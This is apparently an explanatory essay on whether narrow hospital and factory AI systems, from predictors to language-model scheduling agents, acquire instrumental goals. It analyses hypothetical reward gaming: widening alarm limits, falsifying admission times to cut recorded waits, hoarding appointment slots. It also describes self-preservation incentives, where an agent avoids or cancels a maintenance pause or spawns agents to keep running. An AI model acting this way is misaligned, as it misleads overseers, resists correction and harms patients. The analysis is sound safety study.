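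The incentive is more obvious with alarms. A system scored only on having fewer alarms would gain by widening the alarm limits or taking patients off their monitors, much like a plant controller with write access to its own alarms. The hospital could subtract points for every deterioration that staff discover late, but this works only if staff still have some other way to discover it.

Rewarding a system only for its patient's survival encourages more monitoring. If the system incurs no penalty for using tests and monitored beds, it can increase its expected reward by using any that improve the patient's chances at all. Suppose one monitored bed is available, and it would raise one patient's chance of survival by 1 percentage point and another's by 5. A system scored only on the first patient's survival would still claim the bed. This is resource acquisition of the kind the argument predicts,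 though it is limited to the task and to one bed. A system scored on the survival of the whole ward would give the bed to the second patient.

If a system is scored on deaths in hospital and can arrange transfers, it might improve its score by moving dying patients elsewhere. Moving them would not help if the score counted deaths within 90 days wherever they occurred.

None of these incentives concerns the system's own operation. One of them might if the hospital used the same alarms and test results to decide whether to keep the system, and if the system's model and time horizon covered that decision. Bad readings would then threaten the system's continued use, and the system would have some control over which readings staff saw.

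A clinician's approval is a weak safeguard against missing measurements, because the clinician reviews the test orders that the system drafts and may never notice the tests it leaves out. A fixed schedule of lactate tests would stop the system from choosing when to test. If its score were based on a death register that it can't edit, gaps in the chart wouldn't improve that score.

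## Can learning from its own deployment give a narrow system a reason to shape the world?

A sepsis predictor can influence its own training data if its warnings change how patients are treated and the hospital then retrains it on those patients' records. This loop could matter for instrumental convergence because a system that scores better with more predictable patients or more records might come to act in ways that produce them.

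Whether learning from its own deployment gives a narrow system a reason to shape the world depends on three things: whether its predictions change outcomes by accident, whether training rewards it for changing them, and whether the finished system changes them because of what it gains. The last is pursuit in the sense used so far. The first requires only that people act on the predictions.

### Predictions that change what they predict

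*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. For example, a bank predicts that a customer will probably default on a loan and therefore charges a higher interest rate. The higher rate makes default more likely, so the prediction helps make itself true. A prediction can also make itself false, as when a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road and so many drivers switch to that road that it becomes congested.

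Standard theory assumes that a model's data come from a fixed source. Perdomo and colleagues replace this source with *D*(θ), the distribution of cases that results when people use a model with settings θ. A model's performative risk is its average error on the cases that its own use produces:

PR(θ) = average of ℓ(*z*; θ) over cases *z* drawn from *D*(θ)

Here ℓ is the penalty for error on one case. Since θ appears twice, there are two ways to lower the risk. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, call them learning (fitting present conditions better) and steering (moving the data towards cases that are easier to predict).

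In a version of Perdomo and colleagues' coin-flip example, a coin lands heads 70% of the time when the published forecast is 50%, and each point added to the forecast adds 0.2 points to the true chance of heads. A forecast of 70% then produces a true chance of 74%. Retraining on those flips raises the forecast to 74%, which raises the true chance to 74.8%. After a few more rounds the forecast settles at 75%, which equals the true chance it produces. Perdomo and colleagues call such a model performatively stable.

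However, a forecast of about 83% gives the smallest average squared error, about 0.183 compared with about 0.188 for a forecast of 75%. The 83% forecast is too high, because the true chance it produces is only about 77%. But it also pushes the coin further from 50–50, which makes each flip easier to predict.

Retraining doesn't find the 83% forecast because each round fits the latest flips without accounting for the forecast's effect on them. Retraining therefore rewards learning from the flips but not steering them. To find that forecast by trial, someone would have to publish different forecasts and compare the errors that followed each one. This procedure does reward steering, and Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review several algorithms that work this way.

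Retraining can fail to find the best model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers because the data a stable model produces contain no sign that another model would do better. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods for finding stable points lead to the model with the highest performative risk.

Minimizing performative risk is not a safe goal for medicine either. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the field as a search for algorithms whose models work well on the data their own deployment produces. Applied to predicting deaths, that aim could favor a model that makes deaths easier to predict, whether or not fewer people die.

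### A prediction of death that comes true

Suppose a model flags 20 intensive-care patients as certain to die. With full treatment, 12 would die and 8 would survive, so the flag's precision, the share of flagged patients who die, would be 60%. The staff trust the flag and withdraw care from all 20. All of them die, including the 8 who could have lived, and measured precision is now 100%. The model has no goals. It computed a result from each chart and would have computed the same results if the staff had ignored them.

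van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that this can happen under ordinary medical assumptions. In their hypothetical example, a center wants to give fewer end-stage cancer patients palliative radiotherapy, which has side effects. It decides to treat only the patients whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumors usually die sooner, so they lose the treatment, but fast-growing tumors also respond better to radiation. The center therefore withholds radiotherapy from the people it would have helped. They die sooner still, and the gap between the two groups that the model predicted gets wider.

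Researchers often measure such a model by its AUC, the chance that it gives a randomly chosen survivor a better score than a randomly chosen patient who died. In simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues, the AUC of some harmful models rose by more than 0.1 after deployment. When a hospital starts treating only patients with a good prognosis, a rise in AUC means that the model did harm if the hospital used to treat everyone, but that it helped if the hospital used to treat no one. These results cover a simple case, with one yes-or-no feature and a hospital that previously treated either everyone or no one.

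If the hospital scores the model by its precision on the ward, the model's flags affect care, care affects whether patients die, and deaths affect precision. The task therefore meets Ward and colleagues' criteria for an incentive to bring about deaths. But training on stored records can't reward the model for acting on that incentive, because the outcomes are already fixed.

### How an outer loop can reward influence

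Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, studied when training does begin to reward such influence. They define auto-induced distributional shift as a change in an algorithm's inputs that the algorithm itself causes. The change can be good, as when a collision alarm leads to fewer near-crashes, but it can also be harmful. In one real dataset they cite, asthma patients had a lower predicted risk from pneumonia because doctors had treated them more aggressively. If a hospital relied on that prediction to treat them less, the prediction would become false.

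Krueger and colleagues call an incentive hidden if a learner behaves as though the incentive did not exist, and revealed if the learner, with enough capacity and training, would learn the rewarded behavior more often than chance. They built two very simple tasks, called unit tests, to find out which training methods keep an incentive hidden. In each task, a learner can do better later by doing worse now, and it passes if it ignores this option.

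In the supervised test, the learner predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so the best prediction for each is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly zero on the next step, which makes it easy to predict. Such a prediction adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now but can reduce the error later.

The reinforcement-learning test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. The rewards are:

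| Previous move | Defect now | Cooperate now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always adds 1/2 to the present reward and subtracts 1 from the next. Krueger and colleagues set the discount rate γ to 0, so only the present reward counts and a learner that works as intended should defect. An agent that always defects earns −1/2 per step, while one that always cooperates earns 0.

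Standard learners passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners at once. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. Learners often failed when the population was large.

The inner loop adjusts each learner according to the reward immediately after its move, which favors defecting. The outer loop compares learners after their earlier moves have affected what they earn. After ten steps, a steady cooperator is earning 0 and a steady defector −1/2, so the outer loop copies the cooperator. It therefore rewards long-term influence, even though nobody changed the reward or asked for foresight.

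Larger populations and shorter intervals led to more failures. Learners could fail even when the outer loop acted after every step and so had no longer a time horizon than the inner loop. Krueger and colleagues explain this with a population of five cooperators. If one switches to defecting, it earns 1/2 and the outer loop copies it. On the next step it earns −1/2, the lowest score in the group, and the outer loop replaces it. The outer loop favors cooperators because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too. A longer time horizon can also produce cooperation by itself. With a different outer loop that added up the rewards over each interval, cooperation appeared only if the interval was longer than one step.

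Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, sometimes failed even without an outer loop. It estimates the value of each action from the rewards that followed it, and this learner chose at random on 10% of its moves. It usually repeated its previous move, so most of its cooperative moves followed cooperation and earned 0, while most of its defections followed defection and earned −1/2. The averages could therefore make cooperation look about as good as defection. In 10 of 30 runs, the learner cooperated most of the time. This happened only from an unusual starting point, in which the researchers fixed the initial state as cooperative and gave the learner a made-up record of a bad defection. Otherwise it always learned to defect. Setting γ to 0 therefore does not guarantee short-sighted behavior.

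The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so any sacrifice it makes for the future benefits the next learner to arrive instead. In the unit tests, context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of the standard learners and prevented all the Q-learning failures. But learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time when there were only ten of them and the outer loop acted at every step.

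Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender in which showing people an article always increases their interest in its topic, and people who like what they see use the service more. Adding population-based training made the recommenders more accurate, but users' interests drifted faster and further. The extra drift appeared only in recommenders above 60% accuracy, which suggests that a learner must be fairly good at its task before it can exploit the incentive. Context swapping did not help in this simulation.

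### Later experiments, and the nearest medical equivalent

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, ran the recommender simulation again. They found that context swapping reduced the drift at first, by slowing learning, but increased it later. Their own method scores each recommender as though it had not influenced users' preferences, which removes the incentive to change them. This reduced the drift with little loss of accuracy, but some drift remained. Even random recommendations caused some, because the simulated users always grew more interested in what they were shown. Removing a reward for influence therefore doesn't remove accidental influence. The 8 patients would still die if staff withdrew their care, even if the hospital no longer scored its model on precision.

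Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested Q-learning with a reward for long-term engagement. In their simulation, it consistently learned to polarize users with early recommendations so that later ones would succeed more often. The objective includes those later rewards, so it directly gives the system a reason to influence users. A treatment policy rewarded for 90-day survival also has a reason to change its patients, but those changes are the purpose of the treatment.

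These experiments used simulated readers, not patients or factories. The nearest equivalent in medicine is companies choosing between versions of a product. *Non-myopia stories*, a blog post about how AI could acquire long-term goals, argues that engineers' tuning of a training process works like a weak outer loop of selection, but leaves open whether that selection is strong enough to matter.

Suppose a vendor tries two versions of the mortality model on two wards, each with 20 patients like those in the earlier example. Version A reports that all 20 patients on its ward are certain to die, so staff withdraw care and all 20 die. Version B also flags all 20 patients on its ward but reports a 60% risk, so staff keep treating them and 12 die. Precision is 100% for A and 60% for B, so a vendor that selects on precision keeps A. Version A stays in service because of what its outputs did to the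 patients, although nothing in it represents staying in service.

If vendors repeated this over many generations of models, selection would favor outputs that kept a model in use. That would be a form of the self-preservation that Omohundro and Bostrom predict, but it would arise without any plan. A single choice between two versions is far weaker than the selection in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, where populations had up to 1,000 learners and the outer loop could act at every step. The score used to choose between versions also matters more than the loop does. A vendor that compared survival on the two wards would find 8 survivors with B and none with A, and would keep B.

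### What "data-hungry" means

Engineers call a method data-hungry when it needs many examples to reach a given accuracy. A classifier that needs a million scans is data-hungry in this sense, but it does nothing to get them. Whether anything has data as a subgoal depends on who or what chooses to collect it.

Some models help choose which cases people label next, a method called active learning. Suppose radiologists have time to label 100 more scans, and a program sends them the 100 whose predicted probabilities are closest to 50%. The developers wrote that rule because such labels tend to improve the next version. The program applies the rule without comparing outcomes, so getting the labels is the developers' subgoal. A more complex program could estimate how much each label would reduce later errors and choose scans on that basis. Getting the labels would then be an instrumental subgoal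 of the program itself, but it could still only pick 100 scans from a list.

A controller that explores can have information as a subgoal in a stronger sense. Suppose its usual setting earns 5 a day, and an untested setting earns either 8 or 0 a day, with equal chances. Trying the untested setting for one day reveals which. With one day left, the usual setting is better, since the untested one earns 4 on average. With two days left, trying the untested setting first earns an average of 4 on the first day and 6.5 on the second, because the controller can then use whichever setting is better. The average total is 10.5, compared with 10 from using the usual setting on both days.

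This controller accepts a loss on the first day to gain information it can use on the second. If it were guaranteed to learn the answer by the second day anyway, it would use the usual setting on the first, so the information counts as an intended outcome under Ward and colleagues' test. When a controller only tries a random action 10% of the time, like the Q-learner in the unit test, its designers make this tradeoff instead, by deciding that some random trials are worth the losses.

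In a clinic, the untested setting might be a dose that doctors expect to work less well, and the patient who bears the risk may not be the one who benefits. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner point to research on limiting exploration to prevent harm, and they also describe a way to explore less. If engineers know how strongly outcomes can respond to a change of model, they can use data from one deployed model to rule out some poor alternatives without trying them.

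Acting on predictions can also destroy information. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) finds a fundamental trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. After staff withdrew care from all 20 flagged patients, the hospital's records could no longer show that 8 of them would have survived.

A company might offer a hospital a discount in exchange for access to scans because more scans would improve its product. The subgoal of getting more records belongs to the company, not to its classifier, which represents images and labels but not contracts. *Performative Power* (2022) describes how a firm with enough influence over people can steer them towards data it prefers. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner add that a firm without such power can only adapt to existing conditions. In a simple economic model they review, a monopoly has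 the most power of this kind, and competition between two firms with interchangeable services removes it. A hospital worried about a vendor's demand for records therefore needs to look at the contract and its alternatives, since inspecting the classifier would reveal nothing about either.

### Locked models, retraining and approved updates

Developers fix the settings of a locked model before release, and nothing that happens in use changes them. Such a model can still make harmful predictions come true, as with the 20 patients, but exploration can't improve it because it can't learn from the results. In the two-day example, a controller that couldn't change its setting on the second day would gain nothing from a trial on the first. The results of using a locked model can influence the next version only through the people who build and choose it.

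Periodic retraining lets outcomes change the model, and the results can be unstable even when nothing rewards the model for influencing those outcomes. Suppose patients with certain signs of sepsis have a 40% risk of dying with usual care and a 20% risk with early treatment. Staff treat early when the predicted risk is above 30%. The first model predicts 40%, so staff treat these patients early, and 20% die. Developers retrain the model on those records, and it now predicts 20%. Staff therefore stop treating these patients early, and 40% die. The next retraining raises the prediction to 40% again, and the cycle repeats.

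No prediction in this example matches the outcome it produces, so retraining never settles on one. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles under certain conditions, including that a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. The treatment threshold breaks this condition, because moving the prediction from 31% to 29% doubles the death rate. Retraining less often would slow the cycle but not end it.

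Better records could end this problem. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner stress that measuring the effect of predictions requires recording them alongside the outcomes. van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend models that predict what would happen under each treatment. For example, such a model might predict a 40% risk with usual care and a 20% risk with early treatment, and both predictions would hold whichever treatment the staff chose.

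In the United States, a manufacturer can use a predetermined change control plan to describe certain future changes to a model when it first applies for approval, so that it doesn't need a new approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for each one. The loop can then run faster, but only within limits that the manufacturer and the FDA have set in advance. Those limits include the criteria for judging an update, which could reward influence. For example, a plan that accepted any update with higher precision on the ward would accept version A of the mortality model.

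van Amsterdam and colleagues read the FDA's 2023 guiding principles for these plans as calling mostly for monitoring of predictive performance, and find the same emphasis in a paper from the European Medicines Agency. They argue that such monitoring can't protect patients from harmful self-fulfilling predictions. It can also penalize success. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) points out that doctors often want a prediction of illness in order to prevent the illness, and that acting on predictions can make a model's performance appear to decline. In the sepsis example, the first model's warning halves the death rate, but the precision of its flag falls from 40% to 20%. A plan that withdrew a model when its precision fell would remove the warning.

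Checking whether predicted risks match observed rates doesn't solve the problem. van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, if the risks match both before and after deployment, the model has either left treatment unchanged or changed it only where treatment makes no difference. They recommend a trial that gives randomly selected clinicians access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients. A large enough trial would reveal the extra deaths caused by version A, whatever that version's precision.

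## What do language-model agents now do in hospital operations and factory scheduling?

Hospitals and factories used scheduling software long before language models existed. A conventional scheduler accepts only the inputs its designers planned for and returns a timetable. A language model can read requests in ordinary words, and developers can connect it to almost any other program. Adding one to a scheduler may therefore let the system represent and change more. How much more depends on which part of the work the model takes over.

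### What a solver can choose

The job shop is a standard factory scheduling problem in which each job is a fixed sequence of operations. Each operation needs a particular machine for a known time, and a machine handles one operation at a time. The usual objective is to minimize the makespan, the time when the last operation finishes.

Suppose job A needs a cutter for 3 hours and then a press for 2, while job B needs the cutter for 1 hour and then the press for 4. If A goes first, the press works on A from hour 3 to hour 5 and on B from hour 5 to hour 9, so the makespan is 9 hours. If B goes first, the press works on B from hour 1 to hour 5 and on A from hour 5 to hour 7, which cuts the makespan to 7 hours. No schedule can take less than 7 hours, because the press has 6 hours of work and can't start before hour 1. Schedulers call this limit a lower bound, and a schedule that reaches it must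 be optimal.

A solver is a program that searches a mathematically defined set of options for the best one. Scheduling two jobs is easy, but the problem grows quickly as jobs are added. In *Agent-written heuristics versus commercial solvers on unsolved job-shop benchmark instances*, Albrecht, Frazzon and colleagues (2026) worked on a case with 100 jobs, 1,000 machines and 100,000 operations. The best known schedule took 533,080 time units and the lower bound was 522,298, so nobody knew whether a schedule up to about 2% shorter existed.

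A job-shop solver chooses when each operation starts and, in the flexible version, which machine performs it. It can't buy a second press, turn a job away or measure success by anything other than makespan, the total time needed to finish all the jobs. It chooses schedules by their consequences, often over weeks, but its model covers only the jobs and machines that somebody entered. Outpatient clinics have the same form of problem, with doctors as the machines and appointments as the operations, and so do wards that assign patients to beds.

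### Four jobs for a language model

| What the language model does | Example | What it can change directly | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translates requests into the solver's terms | Turns "run ten shifts a week" into new input values | The solver's inputs | Tests with an automotive supplier's planning data |
| Sets the objective's weights | Rates patients' waiting against staff overtime | The objective | Simulated clinics and emergency departments |
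| Proposes the schedule | Picks the next machine for a part, or writes a program that finds a timetable | The timetable | Benchmarks and a laboratory factory |
| Acts through tools | Books, moves and cancels appointments | Live records or machines | Invented patients and a laboratory factory |

All four of these designs are still mainly research, while conventional solvers are in everyday commercial use. *Foundation-Model-Based Agents in Industrial Automation* (Henkel, Gehlhoff and colleagues, 2026) reviews 88 publications about industrial agents built on language models and similar systems. Three quarters described prototypes or early validation, and only eight gave evidence close to real deployment. Scheduling made up 4.8% of the purposes these systems served, compared with 15.3% in an earlier survey of conventional industrial agents. The most common purpose was helping users, at 30.9%.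 The literature search ended in September 2025, so these shares may understate current use.

### Translating requests for a solver

*Multi-agentic production planning utilising simulation and optimisation* (Korth, Benfer and Lanza, 2026) describes a system built for an automotive supplier with five pre-assembly lines, six final assembly lines and more than 1,000 orders a week. A solver still does the production planning, minimizing a weighted sum of unmet demand, set-up costs and storage costs over four weeks. When a planner types a request, such as a change in shift lengths or demand, four agents, all running Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, work in sequence. They decide what steps to take, look up information about the factory, edit the spreadsheets that feed the solver, and test the solver's plan in a simulation of the lines.

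Korth and colleagues ran seven planning tasks 20 times each. The agents completed each step correctly on the first attempt in 80–100% of runs, and in every run after one round of human help. On the task that combined four kinds of change, they prepared the inputs correctly on the first attempt in 90% of runs and updated the simulation correctly in 80%. If those failures were independent, the agents would get both steps right without help in about 72% of runs. The agents took 84 seconds on that task and expert planners took 343, but the solver needed between 10 minutes and 3 hours in either case. The researchers conclude that complex cases still need human oversight.

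Agents can also write the solver's model from scratch. In *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling*, Albrecht and colleagues (2026) test whether agents write correct models for six industrial problems. In *Industrial mechanism-aware multi-agent collaboration of large language models for job shop scheduling*, Yan and Ji (2026) have agents turn a plain-language description into a program and check the result against physical constraints, such as the order of operations.

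Such checks matter because a solver finds the best answer to whatever problem it receives. If a language model enters 2 hours instead of 4 for job B's time on the press, the solver will report a makespan of 6 hours when the true minimum is 7. If the agent were scored on the reported makespan, entering shorter times would raise its score. A simulation with the correct times would reveal the error. In Korth and colleagues' system, however, the agents can also set process times in the simulation, so it would be an independent check only if someone else controlled those times. Nothing in their results suggests that the agents exploited this.

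### Setting the objective's weights

Most real schedules serve several aims, and the solver needs a weight for each one that sets how much it counts. Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues (2026), in *On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems*, tested whether language models can supply these weights for hospitals.

One of their examples is a 300-minute clinic session with one provider, seven patients and 120 possible schedules. One schedule produces 23 minutes of total waiting, 25 minutes of idle time for the provider and 16 minutes of overtime. Another produces 50 minutes of waiting, 15 of idle time and 6 of overtime. Neither is better on all three measures, so the choice depends on how the measures are weighted.

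Three agents, which the researchers prompted to represent patient intake, the provider and the clinic's scheduler, rated the importance of each aim from 1 to 9. At first, all three rated waiting 0.5 to 0.7 points higher when the clinic's description showed longer waits, and each favored the aim that went with its role. The agents then saw one another's ratings and revised their own over three rounds. The researchers used 12 measures of whether an agent favored its own aim more than the other agents did, and all 12 were clearly positive before these rounds. After the agents exchanged only ratings, three were still positive and six had clearly reversed. When they exchanged arguments as well, only one stayed positive. Simply averaging the ratings step by step kept all 12 positive.

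In the second experiment, agents with the perspective of a patient, a physician or an operations manager chose between options instead of rating them. The options were 11 ways to run a minor injuries unit in an emergency department. Longer opening hours shorten patients' waits but require more staff time. The researchers presented the options in pairs, with each pair in both orders, so an agent whose choices didn't depend on the order would pick the first option half the time on average.

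The choices depended largely on which option came first. The smaller of two models picked the first option 85–90% of the time, and adding the waiting times and opening hours did not make its choices easier to predict. The larger model picked the first option 69–82% of the time. The researchers found clear evidence that these outcomes improved prediction in only two of the six combinations of model and role, the larger model as patient and as operations manager. In 6 of 30 choices, the smaller model picked an option that was worse on both waiting time and opening hours, always when the better option came second.

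An agent that picks whichever option comes first isn't choosing by consequences, so this result counts against instrumental convergence in these agents. It is also a reason not to trust their weights. When the larger model played the patient, two reasonable ways of handling the uncertainty in its weights selected different opening hours, 74 and 56 a week, and average waiting times differed by about one minute. All the models were small versions of Qwen3.5 run on the researchers' own machines. The larger one did better, so leading models may be more consistent. The study didn't compare the agents with real patients or staff.

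### Proposing the schedule

*A Large Language Model-based multi-agent manufacturing system for intelligent shopfloor* (Zhao, Tang and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system in which a language model chooses where each part goes next. Every machine has a set of software agents. When a machine finishes a part, one of its agents invites bids from the machines that can do the next operation. Each bid includes the machine's condition and queue. One language-model agent analyzes the bids and recommends a machine, another extracts the decision, and the part moves to the chosen machine.

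The researchers compared the language model with three simple ways to choose a machine: at random, by shortest processing time and by shortest queue. They used 15 test problems and three rules for the order in which each machine takes parts from its queue. The language model produced the shortest makespan in 39 of the 45 comparisons. It also did best in a laboratory factory in Wuxi, China, where the agents controlled real lathes, milling machines and vehicles. But the study didn't include a solver, so it shows only that the model's choices beat these simple methods.

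Later tests of this approach had less favorable results. In *DynaSchedBench*, Cao, Yuan and Liu (2026) had language-model agents make each scheduling decision as it came up in simulated factories where new jobs keep arriving and machines break down. Most agents did not consistently beat strong dispatching rules, which are fixed formulas for deciding what to do next. Agents could do worse with full information about the structure of the problem than with a short summary, and extra tools or rounds of revision did not reliably help. *Guiding Large Language Models with Genetic Programming-Evolved Heuristic Knowledge* (2026) tries to improve such decisions by automatically evolving good rules and giving the model knowledge drawn from them.

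Language models do far better when they write a program that searches for the schedule. Albrecht and colleagues gave Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code one large problem at a time, with a target to beat and no commercial solver. For the problem with 100,000 operations, the agent wrote a program that found a schedule of 525,515 time units, which cut the gap to the lower bound from 2.1% to 0.6%. The same program, unchanged, improved the best known schedules for all ten problems in that family and solved two of them completely. With equal time on the same computer, its schedules were 0–1.8% above the lower bound, compared with 2.6–5.8% for IBM's CP Optimizer and 2.4–4.4% for Hexaly, another commercial solver. Independent programs checked every schedule.

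The advantage did not extend to one set of problems in which robots carry parts between machines and processing takes much longer than travel. A method based on CP Optimizer did better on those. The benchmark problems also have fixed processing times, whereas the agents in *DynaSchedBench* had to react to breakdowns.

An agent that writes its own solver has more freedom than the solver it replaces, because it decides how to search and what to try next. In the autonomous runs, the agent worked in a software container with a five-hour limit, usually with four processor cores and 4 GB of memory, and its output was a timetable. More computing power might have improved the schedules that were still above the lower bound, though not those for the two problems the program solved completely, so this task can create an incentive to acquire more. In a later session, the researchers only set the goal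 of solving as many problems as possible and decided when to stop. The agent chose its own experiments, which is closer to open-ended planning than anything a conventional solver does.

### Acting on appointments

In CareConnect, an experimental appointment assistant, a language model's decisions take effect directly. Hasan, Salman and colleagues built it at the American University of Beirut on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model that was already two years old, and describe it in *Toward Trustworthy Large Language Model Agents in Healthcare* (2026). Patients write or speak to the assistant. Its eight tools let it find free slots, book, reschedule and cancel appointments, list a patient's appointments, list doctors, send confirmation emails and look up practical information such as parking or how to prepare for a blood test.

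Each message first passes through a filter with fixed rules. If the filter detects an emergency or a request for medical advice or a diagnosis, it sends a standard reply and the language model never receives the message. Otherwise the model can call tools for up to ten rounds. Before a tool runs, a separate program checks the request, for example to confirm that the slot belongs to the right doctor. The patient must also confirm any cancellation. Staff don't have to approve bookings.

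The researchers tested CareConnect on 680 invented scenarios, using a database of 30 fictitious patients and 60 fictitious doctors and other providers.

| Type of scenario | Passed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard bookings | 145 of 160 | 90.6% |
| Changes and cancellations | 115 of 130 | 88.5% |
| Requests for information | 120 of 130 | 92.3% |
| Safety | 144 of 150 | 96.0% |
| Unusual cases | 100 of 110 | 90.9% |
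| All | 624 of 680 | 91.8% |

Of the 56 failures, 21 came from conflicting requirements, such as a request for a particular doctor on a day when that doctor had no free slots. In 18, the model lost track of earlier details in a long conversation. Another 11 involved ambiguous dates, such as "next Friday" in a message sent on a Thursday. Hasan and colleagues report that the checks caught every faulty tool call before it reached the database. Presumably they mean only that no record was corrupted, since a program that checks just the form of a request would accept a real slot on the wrong Friday.

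These are failures of competence, and none of them helped CareConnect to achieve anything. Its tools also don't let it add clinic hours, change another patient's appointment or alter the filter. But appointment slots are a resource it can use. If a patient asks for the earliest possible appointment with a doctor who can treat the problem, and it isn't yet clear which of two doctors that will be, an agent could book a slot with each and cancel one later. Holding the extra slot would be a task-bound subgoal, much like keeping spare water in the tank, and would stop another patient from booking it in the meantime. A limit of one booking per request would prevent this.

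Hasan and colleagues compare their 91.8% with 85% for human receptionists, and a cost of about 3 cents per appointment with 75 cents. They took the human figures from industry estimates instead of measuring them, so the comparison is weak. They say real use would require approved clinical trials, a connection to hospital record systems and studies with actual patients. Boresta and colleagues cite other researchers' evaluations of language models for triage, referrals and moving patients from primary to specialist care. Such evaluations test the model's answers, but a hospital that adopted the model would still have to decide whether to let it send referrals or only draft them.

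### Taking over coordination

Some engineers expect language-model agents to take on much more than single tasks. *Agent Manufacturing* (Zhang, 2026) argues that earlier waves of automation took over physical labor and routine decisions but left people to coordinate production. That work includes interpreting what a customer needs, assigning jobs to machines, finding the cause of a fault and settling conflicts between cost and delivery time. Older factory agents could only choose within a fixed procedure, such as whether to bid for a job, while an agent built on a language model can propose a change to the procedure. For example, it could work out why two jobs compete for one press and suggest splitting one job between two machines.

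Zhang's main example, a factory in which agents handle an order from design to quality control, is a composite that no real factory matches. Zhang writes that none of the necessary capabilities is "yet reliable enough for unsupervised industrial deployment". Zhang thinks that people should keep setting the goals and auditing the results no matter how capable the agents become, because somebody has to be accountable.

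The commercial evidence is thin. Zhang mentions Siemens's design assistants at the engineering company Thyssenkrupp and a Siemens project at PepsiCo, in which agents proposed changes to a factory's layout and tested them in simulation. Zhang reports that the PepsiCo project raised throughput by 20% and cut capital spending by 10–15%. These figures come from Siemens itself, so although they are good evidence that it sells such agents, they are poor evidence of how well the agents work. They also concern the redesign of a factory, so they are of little use in judging whether an agent could run its daily schedule.

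One of the new risks Zhang lists is that agents each make a locally sensible choice and together produce a bad result. The system that Zhao and colleagues built largely avoids this, because the bidding agents only report their machines' condition and the system assigns each part according to one shared objective. If a factory instead scored each machine's agent on that machine's own output, an agent could gain by understating its queue or by holding parts that another machine could finish sooner.

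## When does a scheduling goal become an open-ended plan?

Imagine that a hospital uses a program to assign waiting patients to beds. At first, the program is only a solver. Each half-day shift, a clerk enters the free beds and the waiting patients, and the solver returns the assignment with the shortest average wait, then stops. It chooses assignments by their consequences, but it has no variable for itself, for the staff who maintain it or for the next shift.

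The hospital then puts a language-model agent in charge of the solver and extends the agent in four steps.

### Four additions to a bed solver

The language model gives the agent general knowledge, which lets it represent a software update, the IT department that schedules it, and the fact that a paused program assigns no beds. At this stage the agent still only returns a list of beds for one shift, so it can't use that knowledge to avoid an update.

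Once a scheduling agent has email and access to patient records, it can ask a ward to discharge a patient earlier or ask IT to postpone an update.

With memory across days, such as a file of notes it reads at the start of each shift, the agent can finish on Thursday what it began on Monday. But memory alone doesn't make it consider Thursday's waits when it assigns beds on Monday. That depends on its goal. The hospital changes the goal last, from "assign the beds for this shift" to "keep waits short", which also covers later shifts.

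The table follows one subgoal, avoiding a pause, through these steps.

| Version | Choice by consequences | Model | Reach | Horizon | Net gain from avoiding a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver | Among bed assignments | Patients and beds | A list of beds | One shift | None |
| With general knowledge | Among any plans the model considers | Adds updates, IT staff and the agent itself | A list of beds | One shift | None it can obtain |
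| With email and records | As above | Adds live data | Can influence staff and change records | One shift | Only if the pause falls in that shift |
| With memory | As above | Adds earlier events | Can act over several days | One shift | As above |
| With a standing goal | As above | As above | As above | A week or more | Possible for any pause in that period |

*Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems* (Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak, 2026) describes the software that makes such extensions possible, called a harness. It runs a language model in a loop, passes the model's requests to tools and keeps track of what has happened. Some harnesses, such as OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, run persistently and include memory, messaging, scheduled work and delegation to other agents. Because scheduled work doesn't need a new request each day, the harness can turn a series of separate jobs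 into one ongoing job.

Small differences in permissions matter a great deal. An agent that can read the IT calendar can find out about a pause in advance, and one that can also write to the calendar can move the pause. Permission to change the recorded time of a doctor's decision to admit a patient is worse, because the hospital measures waits from that time. By entering it one hour late for every patient, the agent would cut the recorded average wait by an hour without getting anyone a bed sooner. Permission to start other agents could let the work continue through a pause that was supposed to stop it.

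### A one-shift pause under different goals

Patients wait 3.5 hours on average while the agent runs. IT wants to pause it for one of the week's 14 shifts to install an update. Staff would assign beds by hand, and the average wait during that shift would be 6 hours. If every shift has the same number of patients, the weekly average would be (13 × 3.5 + 6) / 14, or about 3.68 hours.

| Week | Average wait without the pause | Average wait with the pause |
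|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.50 hours | 3.68 hours |
| Busy, with 3.9 hours on a normal shift | 3.90 hours | 4.05 hours |
| Ordinary, with a pause on the first shift and an update that then saves 15 minutes a shift | 3.50 hours | 3.45 hours |

If the goal is to minimize the average wait over the week, postponing the pause until next week saves about 11 minutes per patient in an ordinary week. At the start of next week, postponing again scores better for the same reason. An agent planning over several months would gain nothing by moving the pause within that period, but it would gain by getting the pause cancelled.

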